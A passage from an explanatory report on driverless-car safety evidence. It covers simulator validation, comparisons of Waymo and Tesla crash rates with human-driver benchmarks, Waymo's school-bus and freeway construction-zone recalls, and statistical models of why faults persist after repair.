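The correlation at intersections was also very high partly because the simulator started from a recording of the event it was reproducing. Predicting an unrecorded event is harder. And a high correlation can hide a constant error, such as distances that are always too long. *Sim2Val* corrects for such errors, but its results are for average performance. The researchers stress that a full safety validation must also cover rare extremes and known kinds of failure.

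### Realistic images from generative simulators

Neural networks can also generate new camera images and lidar data, or make conventional simulated images look more realistic. In 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues found 41 studies that used such methods to reduce the reality gap. Fourteen used diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise. Another 12 used generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Six used neural rendering, which reconstructs a recorded scene and can show it from new positions.

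Researchers often judge generated images by comparing their overall statistics with those of real images. A set of images can score well even if a few are missing a pedestrian, which could affect whether the simulated car brakes. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) warn that generated images may contain artefacts and hallucinations, and that better images do not correct errors in the car's movement.

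Waymo's claim that its World Model can simulate events such as a tornado is about which scenes engineers can test. To support claims about how a car would behave in them, the 2026 review suggests checking four things:

- whether views from new positions are correct
- whether other road users react realistically
- whether objects remain consistent over time
- whether the camera and lidar data agree.

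The reviewers add that developers should run these checks on data that wasn't used to train or calibrate the simulator. Otherwise the simulator may do well only because it was trained on the test events. Even if a simulator passed every check, the crash rate it produced would still depend on how often each event occurred.

Visual realism isn't always necessary. Liu and colleagues found the roundabout fault in Autoware without simulating any camera images, because the fault was in how the software planned its path. But the small car's single network drove directly from camera images, so image quality determined whether the car completed the course or left the track.

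### What 235 studies measured

The 2026 review covers 235 peer-reviewed studies of the reality gap, selected from 4,195 publications. In 179 of these studies (76%), researchers tried to reduce the gap, and in the other 56 they only measured it. The reviewers sorted the main measurements into four groups: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle movement, and safety outcomes such as collisions.

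| Families measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| At least two | 61 |
| At least three | 9 |
| All four | 3 |

Measuring several families gives a fuller picture but does not show that a simulated test and a real one would give the same verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe how an error in the simulation may change the car's behaviour, which may then turn a pass into a failure. A study can report both image similarity and collision rates without testing whether one affects the other. The reviewers could not tell from their data how many studies had established such a link.

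The small car shows why good results in one family are not enough. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, it followed set paths to within about a centimetre of the real car's path, which is excellent for vehicle movement. But the same test mode gave the wrong result for the single network in all five runs on the hard course.

The reviewers call for shared collections of paired tests, in which the same software is tested in the same situations in simulation and in reality. Each collection should report all four combinations of simulated and real pass or fail. It should also separate routine situations from borderline ones, because routine ones inflate the overall agreement.

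Outsiders can rarely check existing comparisons. Of the 235 studies, 188 (80%) reported no public code, data or other test material. The review excludes industrial reports without formal peer review, so it cannot establish how well developers' private simulators perform. It may also underrepresent failed attempts, which researchers are less likely to publish.

### From finding faults to predicting crash rates

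The evidence is strongest for using simulation to find faults, and much weaker for using it to show that there are none. A simulated failure is useful even if it does not recur every time on the track, because engineers can check it before they change the software. In the pedestrian tests, simulation predicted that eight of the runs would be unsafe. Three were not, but the other five exposed faults in detection, prediction and planning.

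*Sim2Val* shows that simulation can also help estimate average performance when engineers have enough real drives to check and correct the simulation. The result applies to the kinds of road and event in those drives.

Using a simulation to pass or fail a car requires evidence that the simulator is accurate for that test. Euro NCAP, the European organisation that rates new cars for safety, has a virtual-testing procedure that combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. The 2026 review points out that the procedure allows the simulation to assume perfect detection of surrounding objects, so a pass does not show that the car's real sensors would detect them.

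Comparing two software versions may be easier than measuring the safety of either, because a simulator error that affects both equally can cancel out. But the small car's two systems used different sensors, so the simulator's errors affected them differently and reversed their ranking. Versions that share sensors and most of their software should be less prone to this problem, though developers would still need real tests to confirm it.

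None of these experiments tested a prediction of crashes on public roads. To test one, a developer would have to publish a simulated crash rate before a service began, keep the prediction fixed, and compare it with the service's later record. Suppose the developer predicts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about the rate in Waymo's record. If the prediction is correct, there would usually be between 2 and 12 injury crashes over 10 million miles, so only a large error would show. Over 100 million miles, the range would be about 51 to 83, which is narrow enough to reveal an error of about 25% in most cases.

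## What do the crash records of driverless cars show?

Waymo's driverless taxis crash far less often per mile than human drivers on the same kinds of streets. Estimates of the overall reduction range from 68% to 95%, depending on which crashes researchers count and how they calculate the human benchmark. Even so, the taxis had been in about 183 crashes that injured someone by the end of June 2026. Most other operators do not publish the mileage needed to work out a crash rate. Tesla has published its driverless mileage since October 2026, but the total is still small.

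### Waymo's crashes over 271.3 million miles

Waymo counts every crash in the categories below, whoever was at fault. The last two columns show approximate numbers of crashes, calculated from Waymo's rates and percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |
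| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 437 |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 13 | 288 |

The rows overlap because one crash can both injure someone and set off an airbag. Waymo taxis averaged one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, compared with one every 265,000 miles for human drivers. In about 67 of the 80 airbag crashes, airbags went off only in another vehicle. That would be typical of another driver running into the taxi, though the totals alone cannot confirm it.

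Many of the crashes that Waymo reports to NHTSA are very slight. In 41% of its collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. There is no reliable comparable figure for human drivers.

The reductions have been stable as the fleet has grown. In its March 2026 data, Waymo reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes, which implies about 120 such crashes by then. The number of serious-injury crashes stayed at three from March to June, while the number expected with human drivers grew from 38 to 58. Missing police reports may partly explain why the count did not rise.

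### How Waymo selects crashes and adjusts the benchmark

Waymo starts with the crashes it must report under the Standing General Order, so other researchers can check its selection against the federal files. It then removes crashes that a police database would not attribute to the taxi, such as those in which nothing touched the taxi or another vehicle hit it while it was in a valid parking space. For each remaining crash, Waymo records the worst injury to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

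Waymo adjusts the human crash benchmark to match where its taxis drive within each county. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs. If 20% of human driving is in the centre, the city's average is 2.8. If the taxis do 70% of their driving there, the fair benchmark is 4.8. Without the adjustment, a taxi fleet that drove as well as local people would appear to crash 71% more often than human drivers.

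The correction for unreported injury crashes has a smaller effect. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

Waymo's researchers published an earlier analysis in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million rider-only miles up to the end of January 2025. They found statistically significant reductions in injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types they examined was significantly more frequent than with human drivers.

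Peer reviewers examined the study's method, but the study was not independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and did the analysis. But an error in the mileage could not easily explain the result. Waymo would need to have overstated its miles more than fivefold to erase the 82% reduction in its current data.

### The independent study by IIHS

The IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal. They read the companies' descriptions of each crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They accepted a classification when at least two of the three agreed, and discussed the remaining cases.

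The result depends on which crashes are counted. Waymo's cars had 372 crashes on public roads in about 50 million driverless miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million, so Waymo's rate looks 83% higher if all its crashes are included. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 64 of the 372 were definitely or possibly serious enough to report to police. That gives a rate of 1.28 per million, 68% below the human rate (confidence interval for the reduction: 60% to 75%).

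The judgments are subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the finding. Waymo would have had 203 reportable crashes at the human rate, so the researchers would have needed to classify 55% of the crashes as reportable instead of 17%.

Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the federal data. The police were involved in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. They concluded that they had probably counted too many crashes as reportable, which would make their estimate conservative. However, these percentages imply police involvement in about 180 crashes across all companies, slightly more than the 159 they counted as reportable. Raising Waymo's rate in proportion would reduce its estimated improvement from 68% to 64%. This is only a rough check, because police can attend a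 crash without filing a report.

### San Francisco, Austin and the choice of benchmark

The two sets of results differ most by city. Each pair of rates below is per million miles, with Waymo first and human drivers second.

| City | Injury crashes, Waymo, to June 2026 | Change | Police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 and 1.95 | 71% lower | 1.10 and 4.63 | 76% lower |
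| San Francisco | 0.67 and 6.71 | 90% lower | 1.56 and 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 and 2.49 | 65% lower | 1.16 and 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.52 and 3.25 | 84% lower | 3.60 and 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin figure in the IIHS study is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. The true rate could be from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so Waymo could be much safer or much less safe than human drivers there. With one fewer crash, its rate would have been about half the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its data show a clear reduction in injury crashes there.

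The San Francisco results are harder to explain. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, while the IIHS study found a much smaller reduction in all reportable crashes. The IIHS estimate is based on 25 crashes and has an interval from 4% to 58%, so chance may account for some of the difference.

Part of the difference comes from crash severity. When Teoh and colleagues counted only injury crashes, Waymo's rate was about 75% below the human rate in San Francisco and 81% below it across all four cities, almost the same as the 82% reduction in Waymo's own data. Waymo's cars therefore seem to avoid a larger share of injury crashes than of minor ones.

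The human benchmarks also differ greatly. Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in San Francisco, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Correcting the lower figure for unreported crashes raises it only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining difference is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its taxis drive most, while the IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, including surrounding places such as Oakland.

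Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the conditions its taxis face, but it also depends more on modelling. A severe test is to replace it with the IIHS figure of 1.27, without correcting for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would then be 47% lower than the human rate instead of 90% lower. Waymo's rate is lower even against the least favourable benchmark, but the size of the difference in San Francisco is uncertain.

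The IIHS benchmark may even be too low. Injury crashes make up 53% of police-reported crashes in its San Francisco figures, compared with 29% in Phoenix, possibly because police around San Francisco record fewer minor crashes. That would make human drivers there look safer than they are. The official mileage for the area also jumped by 29% in 2024, and the researchers suspect an error or a change in state reporting.

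### Empty taxis

Critics object that the injury rate makes the driving look safer than it is, because a taxi with nobody inside adds miles to the record but has no occupants to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that the taxi was empty in 31 of the 64 reportable Waymo crashes. Of these 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people in the taxi.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all operators, found that 28% of a sample of 167 driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of comparable human crashes. The share was 14% when the driverless car was empty and 44% when it was occupied. Leaving out the empty cars shrinks the gap with human drivers from 38 percentage points to 22, so occupancy accounts for an estimated 42% of the original gap.

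Jang compared the severity of crashes, not how often they happened, so the result does not mean that 42% of Waymo's improvement is an illusion. The effect on the crash rate can be roughly estimated. If every taxi had been occupied, and the share of crashes with injuries had risen from 28% to 44%, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have become about 285. The reduction would then be 72% instead of 82%. This estimate is uncertain because occupied taxis may drive at different times and on different routes from empty ones.

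Waymo's best reply to the objection about empty seats is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so empty seats cannot explain most of the improvement.

Having fewer people in cars also improves safety, provided that empty trips do not add too much traffic. At Waymo's present injury-crash rate, its taxis would have to drive more than five times as far as the human-driven cars they replaced to cause as many injury crashes.

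### Older cars and ordinary drivers

The human benchmark includes old cars without modern safety features, while Waymo's fleet is relatively new. To account for this, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims for human-driven cars, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports their results. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Compared with recent models, which Waymo defines as those from 2018 to 2021, it had 86% and 90% fewer.

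These percentages imply that the recent cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car. Newer vehicles therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage in insurance claims. Waymo took part in the study, so this evidence is less independent than the IIHS results.

Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper, of the MIT Mobility Initiative, as saying that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The IIHS study has since strengthened the evidence for Waymo, but it still compares Waymo with the average driver. For a taxi passenger, the fairest comparison might be with a sober professional driving the same route at the same hour. Waymo says no public data on taxis or human ride-hailing would allow this comparison across a wide range of crash types.

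### Freeways and violations without a crash

Both the Waymo and IIHS comparisons exclude freeways. In the IIHS cities, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways. Waymo has begun to drive on freeways but says it does not yet have enough miles there for a separate comparison. Its results on surface streets cannot show how safe its cars are on freeways, because speeds are higher there and a stopped car creates a different kind of danger.

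Crash records also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a collision. If a taxi runs a red light when nobody is nearby, it still adds a crash-free mile to the record. NHTSA has been examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. None of the reported incidents involved a collision or an injury, so none would raise Tesla's injury-crash rate.

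Some actual crashes are missing from the comparison too. If a taxi cuts off another driver, who swerves and hits a pole without touching the taxi, the operator may have to report the crash to NHTSA, but Waymo would leave it out of the comparison. This matches police databases, which do not count an untouched vehicle as a crashed one, but the comparison therefore cannot measure all the harm that either kind of driver causes.

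Waymo's crash data include crashes in which another vehicle hits a taxi that has stopped unexpectedly in the road. If there is no collision, the data do not show how the stop affected traffic or delayed an ambulance behind the taxi.

### Deaths and fault

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024. Driving the same distance as Waymo's driverless cars in the same cities, human drivers would have been in 1.1 fatal crashes on average. At that rate, human drivers would have a 33% chance of having no fatal crashes, so this record does not show that Waymo's death rate is lower than theirs.

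For the period since then, Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together. Any of the three crashes in that category by June 2026 could have been fatal, and crashes with missing police reports could add to the total. Waymo's public comparison therefore does not show how many people have died in crashes involving its cars, or who was responsible.

Waymo has also studied fatal crashes in simulation. It reconstructed crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but it depends on the accuracy of the reconstructions.

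Waymo does not publish its view of fault, which it describes as a legal determination. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 reportable crashes and possibly in another 5. They attributed the other 54 mainly to someone or something else. Even counting the possible cases, the Waymo car was the main contributor in only 16% of the crashes. That is low, since two equally careful drivers who collided many times would each be the main contributor about half the time.

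The researchers based these judgments on the companies' own descriptions, which may present the automated car favourably. Jang tested a language model that classified crashes from the same kind of description. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these cases. Human readers may do better, but they cannot recover a fact the company left out.

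Insurance claims are another indication of fault because people normally bring liability claims against the party they hold responsible. The reductions of 88% and 92% in the Swiss Re study suggest that Waymo's cars cause fewer crashes, as well as being involved in fewer. However, a claim is not a finding of fault, and insurers may settle one without deciding who caused the crash.

### Cruise, Zoox and Apollo Go

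The IIHS study found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, and 10 involving Zoox, but had no mileage data for either company. Forty-one of the Cruise crashes happened with no human driver in the car. The federal files classified none of the Zoox crashes in the study as driverless.

Cruise's 41 crashes would give a rate twice the human average if its cars had driven 5 million miles, and half the average if they had driven 20 million. Teoh and colleagues considered Cruise's cars definite or possible main contributors in nine (22%) of these crashes, compared with 16% of Waymo's. With so few crashes, the difference could easily be chance.

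One crash affected Cruise far more than its crash totals did. In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged the person and probably made the injuries worse. Cruise stopped its driverless service that October. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and Uber's programme also ended. These crashes revealed serious failures, but they are not enough to calculate either company's crash rate.

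Jang compared the mix of crashes instead of the crash rate so that operators that do not publish mileage could be included. In rear-end crashes between human-driven cars, there is one striking vehicle for every struck one. In the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars, the driverless car struck another vehicle only 0.12 times for every time it was struck. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.14, with a wide interval of 0 to 0.45.

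This suggests that other companies' cars also seldom run into the vehicle ahead, relative to how often someone runs into them. It cannot show that they crash less, because a company with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix of crash types.

Baidu's Apollo Go taxis operate mainly in China, where the American reporting order does not apply, so the federal files have no comparable record for them. A low crash rate for Waymo is not evidence that Apollo Go or Zoox has one, because the companies use different software and drive in different places.

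### Tesla's 3.1 million driverless miles

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Waymo was the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily released its driverless mileage. That same month, Tesla claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026). Even if "notable" incidents included every injury crash, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, which is above Waymo's benchmark of 3.25 for human drivers in Austin, where Tesla began its service.

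Tesla's mileage then grew quickly, passing one million miles in September, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. The company's October safety report covered about 3.11 million miles driven from January 22 to October 18 and listed no injuries, airbag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. More than two-thirds of those miles were in Austin.

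The table shows how surprising this record would be if the taxis were no better than human drivers. The first three rows use Tesla's own estimates for human drivers, as reported by TecnoAndroid. The last two use Waymo's Austin benchmark for serious injuries and the national death rate.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 9.1 | 0.01% |
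| Airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | A little over 0.5 | About 60% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.5 | About 60% |
| Death | 0.03 | 97% |

If Tesla has counted correctly, its driverless taxis have fewer injury crashes per mile than the human drivers in its benchmark. The 3/n upper bound on the taxis' rate is 0.96 per million miles, about a third of the human rate of 2.9 implied by Tesla's estimate. For crashes in which an airbag deploys, the bound is only modestly below the human rate of 1.3. The record is much too short to show an improvement in serious injuries or deaths.

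This record also cannot show whether Tesla's taxis are as safe as Waymo's. A fleet with Waymo's injury-crash rate would average about two such crashes over 3.11 million miles and would have a 12% chance of having none. The miles also covered only some conditions. Just 113,000 were in rain, so the upper bound on the injury-crash rate in rain is 27 per million miles, far above the human benchmark for all weather.

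Tesla's mileage total leaves out miles driven with a safety monitor in the car, so it is hard to compare with the federal crash reports. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers a period that began in June 2025, when every car in the service had a monitor. The number of Tesla robotaxi crash reports had reached 43 by autumn 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI and then edited. Half of the cars were moving at 1 mph or less before the crash.

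Dividing the 43 crashes by 3.11 million miles would overstate the driverless crash rate, because some of them happened on monitored trips whose miles are not in the total. Many of the crashes would also fall below the threshold for a police report. Calculating a fair rate would require Tesla to publish its monitored miles or identify which of the 43 crashes happened during the miles it counted.

The role of remote staff is also uncertain. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter strongly critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) claims that remote operators intervened in five cases and that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles driven. If remote staff were controlling a car directly, those miles would be weaker evidence about the software.

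None of the 43 robotaxi crashes happened on a highway, because Tesla keeps the service on slower roads. Its Cybercab, a car built for driverless use, has been in highway crashes, including one at 53 mph in Philadelphia in September 2026. That car was a prototype with a steering wheel and a test driver, so the federal files list the crash under driver assistance rather than as a driverless crash. The driverless record offers little evidence of how a Cybercab would perform alone at that speed.

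## Why do faults persist after release and after repair?

Road driving tends to reveal a car's frequent faults first, so the rarest can stay hidden for hundreds of millions of miles. A repair can also miss part of a fault or cause a new one, and new cities and types of road bring situations that are new to the software. On city streets, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But twice since 2025, the company has updated its fleet to correct a dangerous behaviour and then had more incidents of the same kind. One case involved stopped school buses, and the other involved closed freeway lanes.

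### A software update and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly drove past such buses, sometimes after stopping for them.

Waymo explained one cause in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. According to Waymo, the feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. Engineers could therefore have tested the feature thoroughly in earlier versions and found nothing wrong.

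Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first known event came on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 in response to media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

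On October 30, a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The cars received it between November 5 and November 17. With the new software, staying stopped for a school bus took priority over keeping out of its way. The formal recall followed on December 10 and covered 3,067 cars, all of which already had the correction. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

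### More violations after the repair

BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported that the Austin school district listed 19 violations for illegally passing school buses in a letter that NHTSA released. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reported that, according to the Austin district, violations continued after software updates, with five in November and another on December 1. Some of the cars involved in November may not have received the correction yet, but every car had it by December 1.

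An incident on January 12, 2026, shows how a repaired car could still pass a school bus. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin. The car sent Waymo's remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A remote worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

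The car had stopped correctly, and the NTSB account does not mention the fault that Waymo had repaired. This time the error came from the person the car asked for help. Five ordinary drivers also broke the law by passing the same bus.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the repair was adequate and find out what caused the later incidents. It wrote that most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished updating the cars. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, and was still open in early December 2026.

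Most of the incidents could have come after the repair even if it made the cars safer, because only eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update, while the period since then has lasted about a year. If there had been 40 incidents in those eight weeks and 60 in the next 38 school weeks, most would have come after the repair, but the weekly number would have fallen from 5 to 1.6. NHTSA's notice gives no rate per mile or per encounter with a bus, so the size of any improvement is unknown. The incidents after the repair show that it did not eliminate the behaviour.

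Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its vehicles behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations suggests that later changes helped, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the authorities act on it.

### Closed freeway lanes, before and after the recall

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, and five months later its cars started driving into construction zones.

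| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| June 16 to 29 | The cars receive new software, and freeway driving begins to resume on June 25 |
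| November 5 | Three cars enter an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| November 9 | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| November 11 | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides in all its markets |
| November 19 | Waymo files a new recall for closed freeway lanes |

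The account of events up to June comes from Waymo's amended recall filing of July 2, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It attributes the Bay Area incidents to software that either did not recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car might have moved between the cones to avoid a vehicle it treated as the greater danger. Better recognition of cones alone would not correct that choice.

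For the repair, Waymo improved the car's recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down if it might be inside one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in such zones, added measures to keep cars away from planned closures, and gave remote staff more ways to help.

Waymo's freeway rides returned gradually, with Bay Area rides due to resume within days of July 30 (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). From October 1 to November 6, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes (AutoSpies, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*). Waymo then narrowed its operating conditions to reduce the cars' exposure to closures. Three days later, another three cars drove into sections that road crews had marked off with cones (Infobae, 2026, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis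 en EE. UU*). Waymo said that none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. The department said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. No one was injured, but a car moving at speed through such a zone has little time to avoid a worker who steps out.

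The ban applies only in California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued to offer rides on surface streets and to test on freeways with trained people behind the wheel. Before the state lifts the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has given no timetable (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

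*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo was still working on the software repair when it announced the recall on November 20, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. At the end of November, the repair was not ready and the cars were still off the freeways.

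### What Waymo disclosed about testing

The recall filings describe the faults in more detail than the tests of the repairs. For school buses, Waymo wrote only that it deployed the correction after "successful validation". For construction zones, neither the July filing nor the original filing, which NHTSA received on June 17, describes any tests. Waymo may still have run some, but outsiders cannot tell how many situations it tried, how closely they resembled the original incidents, or what result would have stopped the release.

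Under the 3/n rule, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation after a repair to be 95% confident that its cars will wrongly pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses. Those encounters have to be representative of the different roads, bus positions and traffic. Waymo began deploying its school-bus correction six days after deciding to release it. Engineers can run thousands of simulated encounters in that time, but collecting as many real ones would take much longer.

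Simulated encounters would also have to include the remote staff. A test that covered only the driving software and assumed correct answers to all the car's questions would have missed what happened on January 12. Engineers could have found that weakness by deliberately giving the car wrong answers and checking whether it still stayed behind the bus.

Companies have good reason to release a correction quickly, because the cars keep driving with the known fault until they receive it. A company can instead take the cars out of the dangerous conditions while it tests, as Waymo did on freeways in May. This removes the immediate danger, but the company loses the income from those rides.

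### Why repairing each fault once leaves many behind

Even perfect repairs would leave faults in the software for a long time. Suppose a car can fail in 1,000 kinds of situation, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles on average, and engineers repair each fault completely the first time it appears. The initial failure rate is 10 per million miles.

The probability that a fleet has not yet met a particular kind of situation after n miles is e^(−n/100 million). After 100 million miles, this probability is e^(−1), or 37%, so about 368 of the 1,000 faults are still in the software and the failure rate is 3.7 per million miles. After 300 million miles, the failure rate is 5% of the original.

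Real situations are not equally common, which makes progress slower. The table below compares this example with a fleet that starts at the same failure rate but has a mixture of faults:

- 100 kinds that each occur once per 20 million miles
- 1,000 kinds that each occur once per 500 million miles
- 30,000 kinds that each occur once per 10 billion miles.

| Miles driven | Failures per million miles, equally common kinds | Failures per million miles, mixed kinds |
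|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 million | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 300 million | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | Less than 0.001 | 3.0 |

With the mixture, the failure rate falls by more than half in the first 100 million miles because engineers soon find the common faults. The next 900 million miles reduce it by only about another third. Almost all the remaining failures come from the 30,000 rarest kinds of fault, and repairing any one of them barely lowers the total. Littlewood and Strigini described the same diminishing returns in conventional software.

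These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true mixture for any fleet. A developer can also do better than the model predicts by finding faults in simulation or by correcting many faults with one change. For example, training a network to recognise all kinds of temporary barrier might help with types that no car has yet encountered.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Engineers can estimate how often new kinds of situation will appear without knowing how many kinds exist. The method comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who credited the idea to Alan Turing. It uses the number of kinds that the fleet has met exactly once:

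rate of new kinds per mile ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (miles driven)

To see why this works, suppose a kind of situation occurs at a rate of r per mile. The probability of never meeting it in n miles is e^(−rn), so it contributes r × e^(−rn) on average to the rate of unseen kinds. The probability of meeting it exactly once is rn × e^(−rn), which is n times as large. This holds for every kind, common or rare, so the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n, equals the expected total rate of unseen kinds.

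In the example with 1,000 equally common kinds, the fleet would have met about 368 of them exactly once after 100 million miles. Dividing 368 by 100 million miles gives 3.7 per million miles, which matches the true rate at which new kinds appear in the model. New kinds should be uncommon if nearly every kind in a log has appeared many times, but many more are likely still to come if the log is full of kinds that have appeared only once.

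The engineers have to count every encounter with a situation, including those the car handles well after a repair. If they counted only failures, and each repair worked, all 632 kinds found so far would appear exactly once. The estimate would be 6.3 per million miles, 72% too high.

The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort incidents into kinds. If Waymo's engineers put all the construction-zone incidents of 2026 into one category, the fleet has met that category many times, so it adds nothing to the estimate. If they separate missed ramp signs from gaps between cones, and divide each by road layout, some kinds will have appeared only once. Broad categories can make the software seem nearly complete when the cars still fail in particular versions of a familiar situation.

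### Cruise and the order of events

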